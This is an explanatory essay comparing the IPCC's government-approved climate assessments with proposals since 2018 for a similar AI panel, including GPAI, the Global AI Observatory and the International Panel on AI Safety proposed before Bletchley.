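# Calls for an IPCC-style assessment of AI and the International AI Safety Report commissioned at Bletchley

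## What an IPCC-style assessment is

Governments commission scientists to assess published climate research through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Since 2018, scientists, technologists and politicians have asked for a counterpart for artificial intelligence (AI). By an IPCC-style assessment, they usually mean a recurring synthesis of existing research, written by scientists under a mandate from governments, that informs policy without prescribing it.

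The best-known attempt at an IPCC-style assessment of AI is the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned it, originally as a "State of the Science" report, at the first of a series of international AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Further summits followed in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and Delhi (February 2026). Chinese, Western and other scientists have also met unofficially since October 2023, in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and in 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI. People usually compare all of these to the IPCC, though they disagree about whether climate is a good model for AI.

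### A panel whose members are governments

Two United Nations agencies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), founded the IPCC in 1988, as the IPCC's *Timeline* (2023) records. The UN General Assembly endorsed its founding that December without a vote. Any country that belongs to the UN or the WMO is a member, and the InterAcademy Partnership's *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)* puts the number at 195.

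The IPCC was new in having states, rather than scientists, as members. *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, traces this choice to dissatisfaction with earlier arrangements. In 1986 the WMO, UNEP and an international council of scientific unions had set up an advisory group of six experts, which one observer likened to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations. The US Department of Energy had dismissed the findings of a 1985 scientific conference because government officials had not prepared them. US agencies also disagreed about how urgent the problem was, and an "intergovernmental mechanism" was the compromise they could all recommend.

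Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the IPCC's first chair, wanted governments involved partly because many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had played no part. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC* gives a less flattering account, in which the Reagan administration and some other governments feared strong pronouncements from independent scientists and wanted their own appointees in control. Both motives probably played a part, and both were reasons to include governments in the assessment process.

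The founding resolution, WMO's *Res. 4 (EC-XL)* (1988), directed the panel to assess the science of climate change and its consequences, and to formulate "realistic response strategies". The second task sounds much like policy advice, and the IPCC has since moved away from it. An IPCC factsheet now describes the assessments as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". They can set out options for cutting emissions and the effects of each, but they do not recommend which one a government should choose.

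### From outline to final draft

The rules for producing a report are in *Appendix A to the Principles Governing IPCC Work* (2013). The Panel consists of government representatives, who meet in plenary and elect a Bureau to oversee the work. Three working groups cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation. Each has its own co-chairs and bureau.

A report starts with a scoping meeting, at which experts draft an outline. The governments that make up the Panel then decide whether to produce the report and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget, all before any authors are chosen.

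Governments, accredited observer organisations and the bureaux nominate authors. The working group's bureau selects the author teams, and it can also choose experts who were not nominated, based on their publications. It must aim for a range of scientific views, regions and genders, with a mix of new and experienced authors and normally two or more from developing countries. The authors are not paid for this work.

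IPCC authors do no new research. They assess what others have published, mainly in peer-reviewed journals. The rules also allow selected literature that has not been peer-reviewed, and even unpublished material if reviewers can obtain it and the authors can justify using it. Where serious scientists disagree, the authors must describe the competing views. They also use a calibrated vocabulary for uncertainty, so that a phrase like "very likely" has a fixed meaning throughout the report.

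An IPCC report goes through three rounds of review. Experts comment on the first draft, governments and experts on the second, and governments alone on the final draft of the summary for policymakers, the short document that most readers see. Expert review normally lasts eight weeks. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who took no part in writing it and help to keep the review fair. According to the IPCC's factsheet on its review process (2024), authors answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, comments and answers together.

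### Line-by-line approval

Governments then endorse the text, at a level of scrutiny that depends on which text it is. The IPCC's *How does the IPCC approve reports?* (2024) distinguishes three levels:

- **Acceptance** applies to the full chapters. Governments agree that these give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, without debating the wording. The cover has to carry the notice "not approved in detail".
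- **Adoption** applies to the longer part of the synthesis report, which draws the three working groups together. Governments go through it section by section, about a page at a time.
- **Approval** applies to the summaries for policymakers. Government delegates must agree every line.

Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, describes the session in which governments approve the draft. It usually lasts about five days and often runs through the final night. Staff project the draft, about 30 pages long, onto a screen. Delegates raise their country's flag to speak, while the passage's authors sit on the podium beside the chair and judge whether each proposed change still fits the underlying chapter. When the plenary gets stuck, the chair sends the objectors and the authors to a side meeting to find wording both can accept. If they still cannot agree, a government can have its dissent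 recorded.

According to Live Science's *How are IPCC reports written?*, the authors can veto any text they consider inaccurate. In practice, by Hughes's account, delegates contest the authors' rulings, and sentences become vaguer or disappear. A government will struggle to insert a claim that the chapters do not support, but it can much more easily remove one that they do support, because it only has to keep objecting until time runs out.

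In 2014, some governments opposed sorting countries by income in the summary on mitigation, fearing that negotiators would use the categories in talks on a new climate agreement. After three days of side meetings, the plenary deleted four figures and all the relevant paragraphs. The authors involved published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*.

### One sentence in Madrid

The most famous sentence to go through this process dates from November 1995, when the working group on physical science met in Madrid to approve its part of the second assessment. John Houghton, who co-chaired the session, recalls in *Madrid 1995* (2008) that 177 delegates from 96 countries attended, along with 28 scientists and 14 representatives of non-governmental organisations. In the draft summary, the sentence read, "The balance of evidence suggests human influence on global climate."

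Five years earlier the IPCC had thought unequivocal detection of a human influence on climate was unlikely for a decade or more. Saudi Arabia now objected that "balance of evidence" was far too strong. For over an hour delegates tried combinations of words: the balance, weight or preponderance of evidence might suggest, indicate or point to an influence that was appreciable, detectable, measurable or discernible. Very late on, the British delegate proposed "discernible" in place of "appreciable", to applause. The approved version was: "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate."

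The change is small but affects the meaning, because an influence can be visible in the data, and so discernible, without being large enough to call appreciable.

Whether governments weakened the sentence overall depends on its original wording, and accounts of that wording differ. In the account published by the National Center for Science Education, the first draft already contained "appreciable", and "balance" was a concession to the Saudis, who rejected "weight" and "preponderance". According to Houghton, "balance of evidence" was in the draft from the start and stayed in despite a Saudi challenge.

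Kevin Trenberth, a lead author who was also there, was furious about the meeting. In *Some impressions of the IPCC Working Group I 1995 Final (Fifth) Plenary*, he accuses Saudi Arabia and Kuwait of deliberate obfuscation and writes that the meeting kept looking for new wording even when the split was 93 to 2. The interpreters left at about eight in the evening, many delegates followed, and only about 30% of the countries were still present at the end. Trenberth writes that Houghton "panicked" and in the last hours accepted Saudi wording throughout. Houghton remembers no unsatisfactory compromises and says the final text was clearer and more accurate than the draft.

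Neither was a neutral witness, since Houghton had run the meeting and Trenberth had lost arguments in it, including one over a heading on how airborne particles mask global warming. The word "throughout" is hard to reconcile with Houghton's version of the key sentence, but both agree that a couple of determined delegations could hold up almost everyone else. Such delegations could not always win. When Saudi Arabia and Kuwait failed to get "preliminary" into another sentence, the meeting agreed to name them as dissenters in a footnote, which they later asked to have removed.

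The row continued after the meeting. In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, alleged in the *Wall Street Journal* that the authors had altered the underlying chapter after its approval. Houghton, Bolin and a colleague replied that the authors had followed the rules. The present rules allow such changes if they are needed to make a chapter consistent with the summary. This seems odd at first, since one would expect the summary to follow the chapter, and it gives the approval session some indirect influence over text that governments never debate.

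Governments and many scientists put up with all this because the sessions create what Chris Field and Vicente Barros, two former members of the Bureau quoted in *Governmental Approval*, call "broadly shared ownership" of the findings. A government that has agreed a sentence word by word cannot easily dispute it at the next round of climate talks.

### How long a cycle takes

The IPCC publishes a full assessment every five to seven years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* (2008). The seventh is in preparation, but its timetable is in dispute. The bureaux selected the authors in August 2025. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four schedules under consideration, with the first report due in April or May 2028 and the last between September 2028 and July 2029.

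The dates matter because countries will take stock of their collective progress under the Paris Agreement in 2028. Carbon Brief's *Why a pivotal IPCC meeting in Ethiopia ended in 'profound disappointment'* (2026) explains that India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and mitigation after that stocktake. The October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without a decision. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments resumed the session online in early December, agreed a budget for 2027 and put off talks on the timetable until March. Robert Vautard, a working group co-chair, said that work could continue, "but under very difficult conditions".

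### Mandate, governance and three kinds of independence

Three terms help in comparing the IPCC with any body set up to assess AI. A body's *mandate* sets out what it must produce, on what subject, for whom and for how long. Its *governance* is the set of people who appoint the authors, comment on drafts, settle disputes and run the office. *Independence* means freedom from control over the text, and it has to be judged separately for governments, companies and the sponsor who pays, because a body can be well protected against one and exposed to another.

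The IPCC is designed to have little power to resist governments, at least over its summaries. The chapters are better protected because governments accept them as a whole. In practice, fairly few governments exercise this control. Hughes counted interventions in the working groups' approval sessions for the sixth assessment and found that the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of them. Most countries that have attended sessions to approve a synthesis report sent one delegate on average.

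Companies have much less control. They have no seat on the Panel and no say in the consensus, but industry groups can attend as observers, and observer organisations may nominate authors. At the first approval session, in 1990, lobbyists could also propose wording from the floor, until the co-chair restricted this in 1995. By then, companies could influence the text through governments that shared their interests. The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group backed by the energy industry, worked closely with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations, and its head exchanged notes with the Saudis during the Madrid session.

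The IPCC's member governments fund it through voluntary contributions to a budget of about $9 million a year, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. Because many governments pay, no single one can dictate the text. The departure of the United States has tested this arrangement, but the assessment has continued. The US announced in January 2026 that it was withdrawing from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*), and in March it did not attend the Panel's session in Bangkok (Bloomberg Government, *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back*, 2026).

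But a sponsor that cannot rewrite a report can still underfund it. The IPCC's fundraising paper (2026) shows that the IPCC spent 6.9 million Swiss francs from its trust fund in 2025 and received 3.8 million in contributions, so the fund's cash balance fell from 17.8 million to 14.7 million.

### Eight questions for every later case

The same eight questions apply to each proposal and each body for AI. For the IPCC, the answers are these:

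| Question | The IPCC |
|---|---|
| Who commissions the assessment? | Member governments, in plenary |
| Who picks the authors? | The bureau of each working group, from nominations and from outside them |
| Who has the last word on the text? | Governments, by consensus, on the summaries, with authors checking each change; lead authors on the chapters, subject to governments' acceptance |
| What is in scope? | The physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation, within an outline that governments agree |
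| Does it recommend policy? | No, but it assesses policy options |
| What sources may it use? | Mainly peer-reviewed literature; other material if the authors can justify it |
| How often does it report? | A full assessment every five to seven years, with special reports on single topics |
| Who pays and who hosts? | Governments pay through voluntary contributions; the WMO hosts the secretariat in Geneva |

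## Early plans for an AI panel, 2018 to September 2023

Politicians made the first serious attempt to build an IPCC for AI. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, proposed an international panel in March 2018 when he presented France's national AI strategy, according to Nicolas Miailhe (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*. Canada, which chaired the Group of Seven (G7) large democracies that year, joined him in June. By the time the two countries launched an organisation in 2020, its main work was running projects.

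### The International Panel on AI

In the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a minister from each country called for an "international study group" of experts from government, science, industry and civil society. The experts would work independently, and their main task would be to analyse what people needed to know about AI and its consequences. The ministers also wanted the group to share best practices and help countries coordinate.

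By December the study group had become the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI). Canada's Prime Minister, Justin Trudeau, published a proposed mandate, under which the panel would guide the responsible adoption of AI, "grounded in human rights", and produce "reports and assessments, at the request of its members". Its remit was very broad, covering technical advances, economic change, human rights, society, geopolitics and cultural diversity. The suggested themes included privacy, trust and the future of work, but not safety.

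The plan for IPAI already differed from the IPCC model. IPAI would have written assessments when its members asked, not on a regular cycle. It was also supposed to guide policy development, which comes closer to giving advice than IPCC reports do. The mandate left open who would choose the authors and who would approve the final text.

### Miailhe's argument

Miailhe's essay appeared on 20 December 2018, a couple of weeks after the announcement. He is a policy researcher who co-founded a think tank called The Future Society, and he published the essay with the United Nations University. His argument has roughly five premises:

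1. Countries differ in how much risk they will accept from AI. In a 2017 survey by the consultancy PwC, people in Nigeria, Turkey and South Africa were about twice as willing as people in Britain, Germany and Belgium to let a robot perform major surgery on them.
2. Companies and states are competing hard, in markets where the winner tends to take everything. Countries that insist on safety and privacy may fall behind, at least for a while, so there is pressure on everyone to lower their standards.
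3. Governments therefore need to act together, and they can borrow from the ways they have handled climate change, arms control, trade and finance.
4. AI resembles climate change in being complex, uncertain and ambiguous.
5. The IPCC built international consensus on climate science, and this laid the foundation for policies that culminated in the Paris Agreement.

He concludes that an IPCC for AI could help to build "a solid base of facts and benchmarks".

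The argument is weakest in the step from the second premise to the conclusion. A race to lower standards is a problem of incentives. A government may know how risky a system is and still permit it because it expects a rival to go ahead anyway. Better facts help most where governments underestimate a danger or cannot agree on how to measure it. Miailhe seems to recognise this, since he also wants binding laws and industry standards, and he calls the IPCC a "starting point".

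The climate analogy is also weaker than he suggests. Climate scientists had agreed physics and long measurement records to assess, but in 2018 nobody had anything comparable for the social effects of AI. The IPCC was founded 27 years before the Paris Agreement, so even a successful panel might be slow to affect policy.

Critics had accused the IPCC of expressing uncertainty imprecisely and of paying too little attention to political and cultural context, and Miailhe thought an AI panel would have to do better on both. He also thought it should be more open to civil society. He wanted it to be stricter about sources from outside peer-reviewed journals, because writing on AI mixed serious reports with scaremongering. Rules for such sources matter more for AI than for climate, since a lot of important AI research never goes through a journal.

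### From panel to partnership

In May 2019 Canada and France published a draft of the *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. Most of it is a list of ten values that participants would promise to follow in their own use of AI, including human rights, innovation, openness, sustainable development, democratic institutions and the free market. The last two would have made the declaration hard for China to sign. The draft mentions understanding and sharing research results but contains no commitment to assess anything, although separate terms of reference were to govern the panel's work.

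The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) set out a structure for the panel, with a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups on particular topics and an annual conference of experts. The two countries planned to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz that August. Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the European Union, India and New Zealand had expressed interest. The G7's *Chair's Summary* of the ministers' meeting in Paris has the same list and names the United States among those attending, so the US took part in the discussion but was the only G7 country that did not sign up.

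The G7 leaders did not launch the initiative at Biarritz. Their *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019) only has them "acknowledge" it, under its new name, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). In October Macron announced that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, would host its secretariat, with centres of expertise in Paris and Montréal. FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* gives the date and reproduces the launch announcement.

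Some people still hoped to return the partnership to the original idea. That same month, three Swiss policy researchers, Kohler, Oberholzer and Zahn (2019), urged their government in *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence* to help turn GPAI into a UN panel or start a new one. They wanted scientists nominated by governments, three working groups and regular reports. Decisions would need a qualified majority, which would avoid the deadlocks that consensus causes at the IPCC. As an example of what was missing, they noted that no institution continually tracked how much computing capacity the world had, or where it was. But by November, officials were drafting a blueprint that started from the OECD, Montréal and Paris, according to Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019).

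GPAI finally began work on 15 June 2020 with 15 founding members, including the United States. The members promised in their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and "applied activities". Four working groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Their experts would also look at how AI could help with the COVID-19 pandemic. Science|Business reported that Canada had committed up to C$15 million over five years, and that the most prominent recruit was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Bengio co-chaired the group on responsible AI and later chaired the International AI Safety Report.

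### What GPAI did instead of assessing

GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) describe a body whose experts carry out projects, such as building datasets and tools or collecting good practices. The experts focus on applying AI and putting the OECD's principles into practice, and do not work on high-level norms, policy or national defence.

One sentence still reflects the original idea, giving GPAI the job of assessing "scientific, technical and socio-economic information" about AI, along with "options for adaptation and mitigation". This climate-policy language is odd in a document about AI, and presumably comes from the IPCC's principles, which describe the IPCC's own role in nearly the same words. GPAI's experts can review existing research, and they write an annual report that covers trends in AI. But that report mainly synthesizes their own groups' work, and it has to take members' interests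 into account.

Ministers approve GPAI's themes, and their representatives appoint the experts and approve each year's projects, by a two-thirds majority if anyone objects. Unlike governments in the IPCC, they do not go through the reports line by line. Each publication carries a notice of whose views it represents. One government would therefore struggle to weaken a finding, as Saudi Arabia tried to do at the IPCC's meeting in Madrid, but governments together can decide that the experts will not study a question.

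Companies had a more direct role at GPAI than at the IPCC, because one of the experts on GPAI's steering committee represented industry. According to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, last updated in November 2021, it had 100 to 150 experts, who volunteered about six to eight hours a month. That may be enough time for a small project, but it is not much for a survey of the whole field.

### How much did the United States change?

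*The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020), a WIRED article, gives the best account of the American objections. By January 2020 the other six G7 countries supported the plan. Cédric O, the French digital affairs minister, said there was "a common consensus but for one country". Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, worried that the group "could be too heavy-handed" and hold back the technology. She also thought it would duplicate work at the OECD, which already had a network of AI experts and a set of principles that the US had endorsed.

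The US changed its mind in May 2020. According to the South China Morning Post, Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, acknowledged that the Trump administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements, but he considered this one important as a check on China's approach to AI.

American resistance almost certainly delayed the launch, though the pandemic may explain some of the delay in the last few months. The resistance may also have strengthened the link with the OECD. When Parker complained of duplication, France and Canada answered that the OECD would partly support the partnership and that they had designed it to complement the OECD's programmes.

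It is much less certain that the US also turned the panel into a project body. The timing suggests it may have, because the word "panel" disappeared between May and August 2019, when France needed all seven leaders to agree on a text. A government worried about heavy-handedness would also prefer a body that runs projects and avoids setting norms. But neither Simonite nor Science|Business attributes the change to Washington. The plan had also started to change before then. The December 2018 mandate already combined assessment with guiding adoption, and the May 2019 declaration hardly dealt with assessment. Parker complained about restrictions on AI and did not object to scientists reviewing the evidence.

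### New calls in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and heads of government quickly took up the subject of AI. Several people then called for an IPCC-like body, mostly without taking GPAI into account.

In May 2023 Joseph Bak-Coleman, who studies collective behaviour, the computer scientist James Mickens, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci and colleagues called for an intergovernmental panel in a *Nature* comment, *Create an IPCC-like body to harness benefits and combat harms of digital tech*. The panel would represent UN member states and synthesise the evidence on emerging information technologies in general, not only AI. It would also identify where companies and others disclosed too little for anyone to judge a technology's effects, and could motivate regulators to demand more transparency and auditing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argued that countries could hardly negotiate without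 "a clearer picture of what is happening and why".

The New York Times (2023), in *With Climate Panel as a Beacon, Global Group Takes On Misinformation*, reported that more than 200 other researchers, from 55 countries, introduced a group on misinformation that month without waiting for governments. The climate panel inspired the group. In its first report, the group questioned whether content moderation, one of the most common ways to fight falsehoods online, worked as well as some alternatives.

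In July a mixed group of academics and policy researchers proposed something more ambitious. Geoff Mulgan, a professor of public policy at University College London, and Thomas Malone, a management professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the proposal with four people from research non-profits. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, complained that "no institutions exist to advise the world" on AI's risks and opportunities. They wanted an observatory with six functions:

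- a global database of incidents involving AI, in a standard format;
- a registry of the systems with the largest social and economic effects, ideally with rules on giving outsiders access to models;
- shared data on spending, places, uses and applications;
- working groups on the effects of AI in areas such as jobs, education, media and health care;
- policy options for governments, possibly including model laws;
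- an annual report, with predictions about technologies likely to go live in the next two or three years.

Only the observatory's working groups and annual report look much like the IPCC. Mulgan and colleagues thought a review of published research would miss too much, because companies keep much of the most important work secret. The observatory would collect its own data, work faster than the IPCC, gather contributions from thousands of scientists and citizens, and perhaps reward whistleblowers. Its incident database could cover present harms as well as future ones. In an essay for *Noema* magazine, Mulgan and Siddarth use the example of Rotterdam's trouble with an algorithm for welfare payments.

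The data for a registry of AI systems would be hard to get because it depends on what developers are willing, or legally obliged, to hand over. Climate scientists, by contrast, can measure the temperature without oil companies' permission. The proposal acknowledges that the observatory would have to persuade big companies to take part, but it does not explain what would happen if they refused.

The plan also has some tension in it. Mulgan and colleagues promise to focus on facts and leave prescription to governments, yet they offer to draft model laws. *The world needs a global AI observatory*, a shorter version by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, omits the model laws and the general data on spending and uses.

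On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, praised the IPCC in her annual address to the European Parliament and called for "a similar body for AI" (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She wanted it to cover both the risks of AI and its benefits for humanity. She hoped it would allow a fast, globally coordinated response, building on the Hiroshima Process, the G7's talks on AI. She did not mention GPAI, although the EU had helped to found it.

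Von der Leyen also wanted tech companies "around the table" with scientists and independent experts. Macron and Trudeau had given industry a place from the start. The scientists writing in *Nature* were more concerned about what companies were not disclosing. Companies hold information that a panel would need, but if they helped write its findings, they would have a say over the evidence on their own products.

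## The October 2023 proposal for an International Panel on AI Safety

On 19 October 2023, five weeks after von der Leyen's speech, Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt proposed an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) in a *Financial Times* article, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023). Suleyman had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and now ran a start-up, Inflection AI. Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google. They wanted to give the coming summit at Bletchley Park something practical to work towards. A week later, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, suggested a similar panel in a speech.

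Suleyman and Schmidt complained that lawmakers did not understand what AI was, how fast it was developing or where the main risks lay. They thought politicians should learn this before they "charge head first into over-regulating". The panel would gather other people's findings, as the IPCC does, without doing primary research or proposing policy. They argued that this would make it cheap to run and help it avoid the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role.

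The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published a longer version on 27 October. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out seven design principles and a mission. Three of its seven authors came from technology companies: Suleyman, Schmidt and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The others were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Carnegie's president and a former judge; Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group; Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; and Philip Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat. Amodei had been a researcher, but none of the seven was then working as an academic scientist. Academic computer scientists were much more prominent among the signatories of the first IDAIS statement that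 month.

In August 2023, Bremmer's firm, Eurasia Group, had published a more ambitious plan, *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), which called for three bodies. The first was a scientific panel convened by the United Nations. The second would respond to crises caused by AI, much as central banks and regulators respond to financial ones. The third would bring together the United States, China and their largest technology companies to monitor advanced chips and data centres. IPAIS corresponds to the first and mildest part of this plan, but without the UN.

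### What the design principles would require

The first principle is global engagement. Suleyman and colleagues wanted experts from around the world so that "responsible governments" and companies would trust the results, but they did not say which governments counted as responsible. A credible panel would almost certainly have needed Chinese scientists. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) treats the participation of the countries most involved in developing advanced AI as an "absolute minimum". American companies would then have had to share confidential information with a panel that had Chinese members.

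The members would also have been different from the IPCC's. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted computer scientists and researchers to lead the panel, not diplomats or political appointees. This would have protected it from the kind of pressure Saudi Arabia applied in Madrid. But governments accept the IPCC's summaries partly because they have approved every line, and IPAIS would have needed another way to win their trust.

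The second limit was on subject matter. IPAIS would have covered safety and security and left nearly everything else to other bodies. A panel with a narrow remit can work faster, but someone has to decide whether a problem such as a biased welfare algorithm counts as a safety issue. A narrow remit can also reduce support for the panel. Pouget and colleagues point out that many countries, including China and France, worry at least as much about missing out on AI's benefits as about its risks. Widening the scope to satisfy them slows the panel down, and countries such as Britain and the United States may feel that it dilutes the discussion of risk.

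IPAIS would have had no power to regulate or make policy. The UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation is a good precedent for this. It has assessed the effects of radiation since 1955 and leaves safety standards to other bodies. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, argue that this separation has kept the committee credible through decades of geopolitical tension. But a panel without powers depends on governments wanting to hear its findings. Velasco and colleagues give the example of an international assessment of agriculture that more than 400 experts worked on between 2005 and 2008. It criticised industrial farming, and several major countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, rejected it.

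Under the heading "Impartial", Suleyman and colleagues mostly discuss trade secrets. The panel was to protect companies' intellectual property so that all the main developers would be comfortable sharing detailed information. It would have needed secure storage, confidentiality agreements and rules to stop an expert from carrying one company's secrets to another. The IPCC's rules would not allow a report to rely on test results that its reviewers could not see. If IPAIS had done so, readers would have had to trust the report's authors about those results.

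The panel was also supposed to help develop internationally recognised benchmarks, meaning standard measures of what AI systems can do, where none had been agreed. This is hard to reconcile with the promise to do no primary research. Developing a benchmark involves writing a test, running it on many models and checking that a high score reflects the ability in question, which takes engineers, computing power and access to the models. Suleyman and colleagues expected a network of safety institutes to do research directly, so the panel could perhaps have commissioned the tests from them and remained fairly cheap.

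Finally, it needed stable funding that would leave its analysis completely independent. Velasco and colleagues describe how similar bodies are funded. The radiation committee draws on the UN's regular budget, which is reliable but limits its size. The IPCC receives voluntary contributions, which allow it to work on a larger scale but make it dependent on donors. The equivalent panel on biodiversity has to raise money constantly for its trust fund. The IPAIS proposal does not specify which of these models to use, or rule out money from AI companies.

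Suleyman and colleagues described the qualities they wanted in a panel, but not the rules that might produce them. They did not specify who would found the panel, appoint its experts or settle disputes over the text. They left its governance for further discussion, along with funding, international support and ways to avoid politicisation.

### Forecasts and timelines

IPAIS was meant to forecast AI developments as well as summarise existing research. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted "evidence-based predictions about what's coming", including where AI models might be in three years. The Carnegie text adds "estimated timelines for technological milestones".

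IPCC reports also make projections, but they draw on published climate models, which rest on well-understood physics and show what would happen at different levels of emissions. AI had nothing comparable in 2023. Researchers could extend past trends, survey experts or write scenarios, and the results depended heavily on the assumptions they chose. If a panel had predicted when AI would reach some milestone, it would have been offering its own judgement, even if it cited published research.

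There was still a good reason to want forecasts. Three months earlier, researchers from universities, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had examined a similar body, a "Commission on Frontier AI", in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). They pointed out that governments may have to act on some dangers before they appear. This is difficult without a widely accepted account of where the technology is going. A review limited to established findings would tend to arrive too late for such dangers.

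But forecasts are also easy to politicise. Pouget and colleagues think governments are especially likely to dilute highly uncertain findings, such as the likelihoods a panel assigns to future scenarios, so they would leave forecasting to independent academics. Companies also have a stake in forecasts. A prediction of rapid progress helps a firm raise money, and a prediction of imminent danger may bring rules that it would rather avoid, or that hurt its smaller rivals more.

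### Free of commercial bias, with the companies' help

Suleyman and colleagues wanted the panel's analyses to be "independent of opinion and commercial bias". Yet Suleyman and Amodei ran companies whose models the panel would have assessed, and Schmidt had invested in both. This doesn't show that the proposal was insincere, since people inside the leading companies knew better than most how much outsiders could not see. The proposal gives companies no vote on the findings, but it doesn't bar their employees from serving as experts, and it calls for the panel to pool knowledge from the private sector.

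The bigger problem is how the panel would have obtained its evidence. Suleyman and Schmidt admitted that transparency from the leading companies was essential, since businesses did much of the most advanced work. They hoped a trusted panel would create an expectation that companies share information even before any law required it. If companies withheld information, the panel would collect whatever was public.

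That leaves the companies to decide what the panel sees. A firm with no control over the text could still influence it by sharing only its flattering results. Pouget and colleagues warn that commercial competition, legal worries and conflicts of interest may affect what companies choose to share.

In December 2023, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), who had co-authored the proposal, wrote in the essay *Building Blocks for AI Governance* that the businesses and technologists who would control AI "have little incentive to self-regulate". If so, they would also have little incentive to volunteer evidence against their own products, which is a reason to doubt that goodwill would be enough. Bremmer and Suleyman proposed making companies parties to international agreements. This might get more information out of them, but it would also give them more influence over the rules.

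Pouget and colleagues instead suggest using trusted intermediaries. A public agency or non-profit would collect confidential data from companies, combine and anonymise it, and pass the results to scientists. This could work well for secrets that a company is willing to share in some form, but much less well for results it would prefer to hide. Governments would probably need to require companies to report those. Pouget and colleagues mention such requirements, along with "safe harbor" rules, which protect companies from some of the legal consequences of disclosure.

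*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, warns that AI developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems. An assessment body would need protection from their influence, but it would also need broad participation to be legitimate. This problem remains unsolved. According to Velasco and colleagues, older panels never fully faced it because they mostly assessed research from universities and public institutions.

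### How far the climate analogy holds

The case for copying the IPCC is much like Miailhe's in 2018, that governments can act together more easily when they agree on the facts. AI, like greenhouse gases, can cause harm across borders, so one country's rules may not be enough. Pouget and colleagues call shared scientific understanding a "necessary precondition" for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though they add that it does not guarantee cooperation. The IPCC has also shown that a body can become the main authority on a subject without doing its own research.

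The facts are harder to establish for AI, however. A thermometer reading means much the same thing everywhere, but an AI system's test score may be a poor guide to what the system will do in a hospital or in the hands of a criminal. Pouget and colleagues note that nobody systematically collects information on what AI systems can do or what effects they are having.

There was also much less research to assess on the risks of advanced AI than on climate change. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote a recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. They add that a mature discipline helps to protect a panel from politics, because governments find it harder to push authors away from findings that most of a large field accepts. An AI panel would have had much less of this protection.

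The field's pace also makes a panel's work harder. Researchers publish much AI work outside journals because they want it to have an effect quickly, so a panel has to check the quality of its sources itself. It also has to report much more often than the IPCC, since AI can change a lot in a few months.

Bremmer and Suleyman raised another difference between climate and AI policy in their December essay. Climate policy has one overriding objective, to cut emissions. Governments want AI policy to encourage innovation, prevent dangerous systems from spreading and gain an advantage over rivals without starting an arms race. Knowing the facts would not settle how to weigh these aims. Two months after proposing a panel inspired by the IPCC, they also wrote that AI "doesn't resemble any previous challenge", which somewhat weakens the analogy.

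I think these differences would make a close copy of the IPCC fail, but they are a much weaker objection to the basic idea of an assessment.

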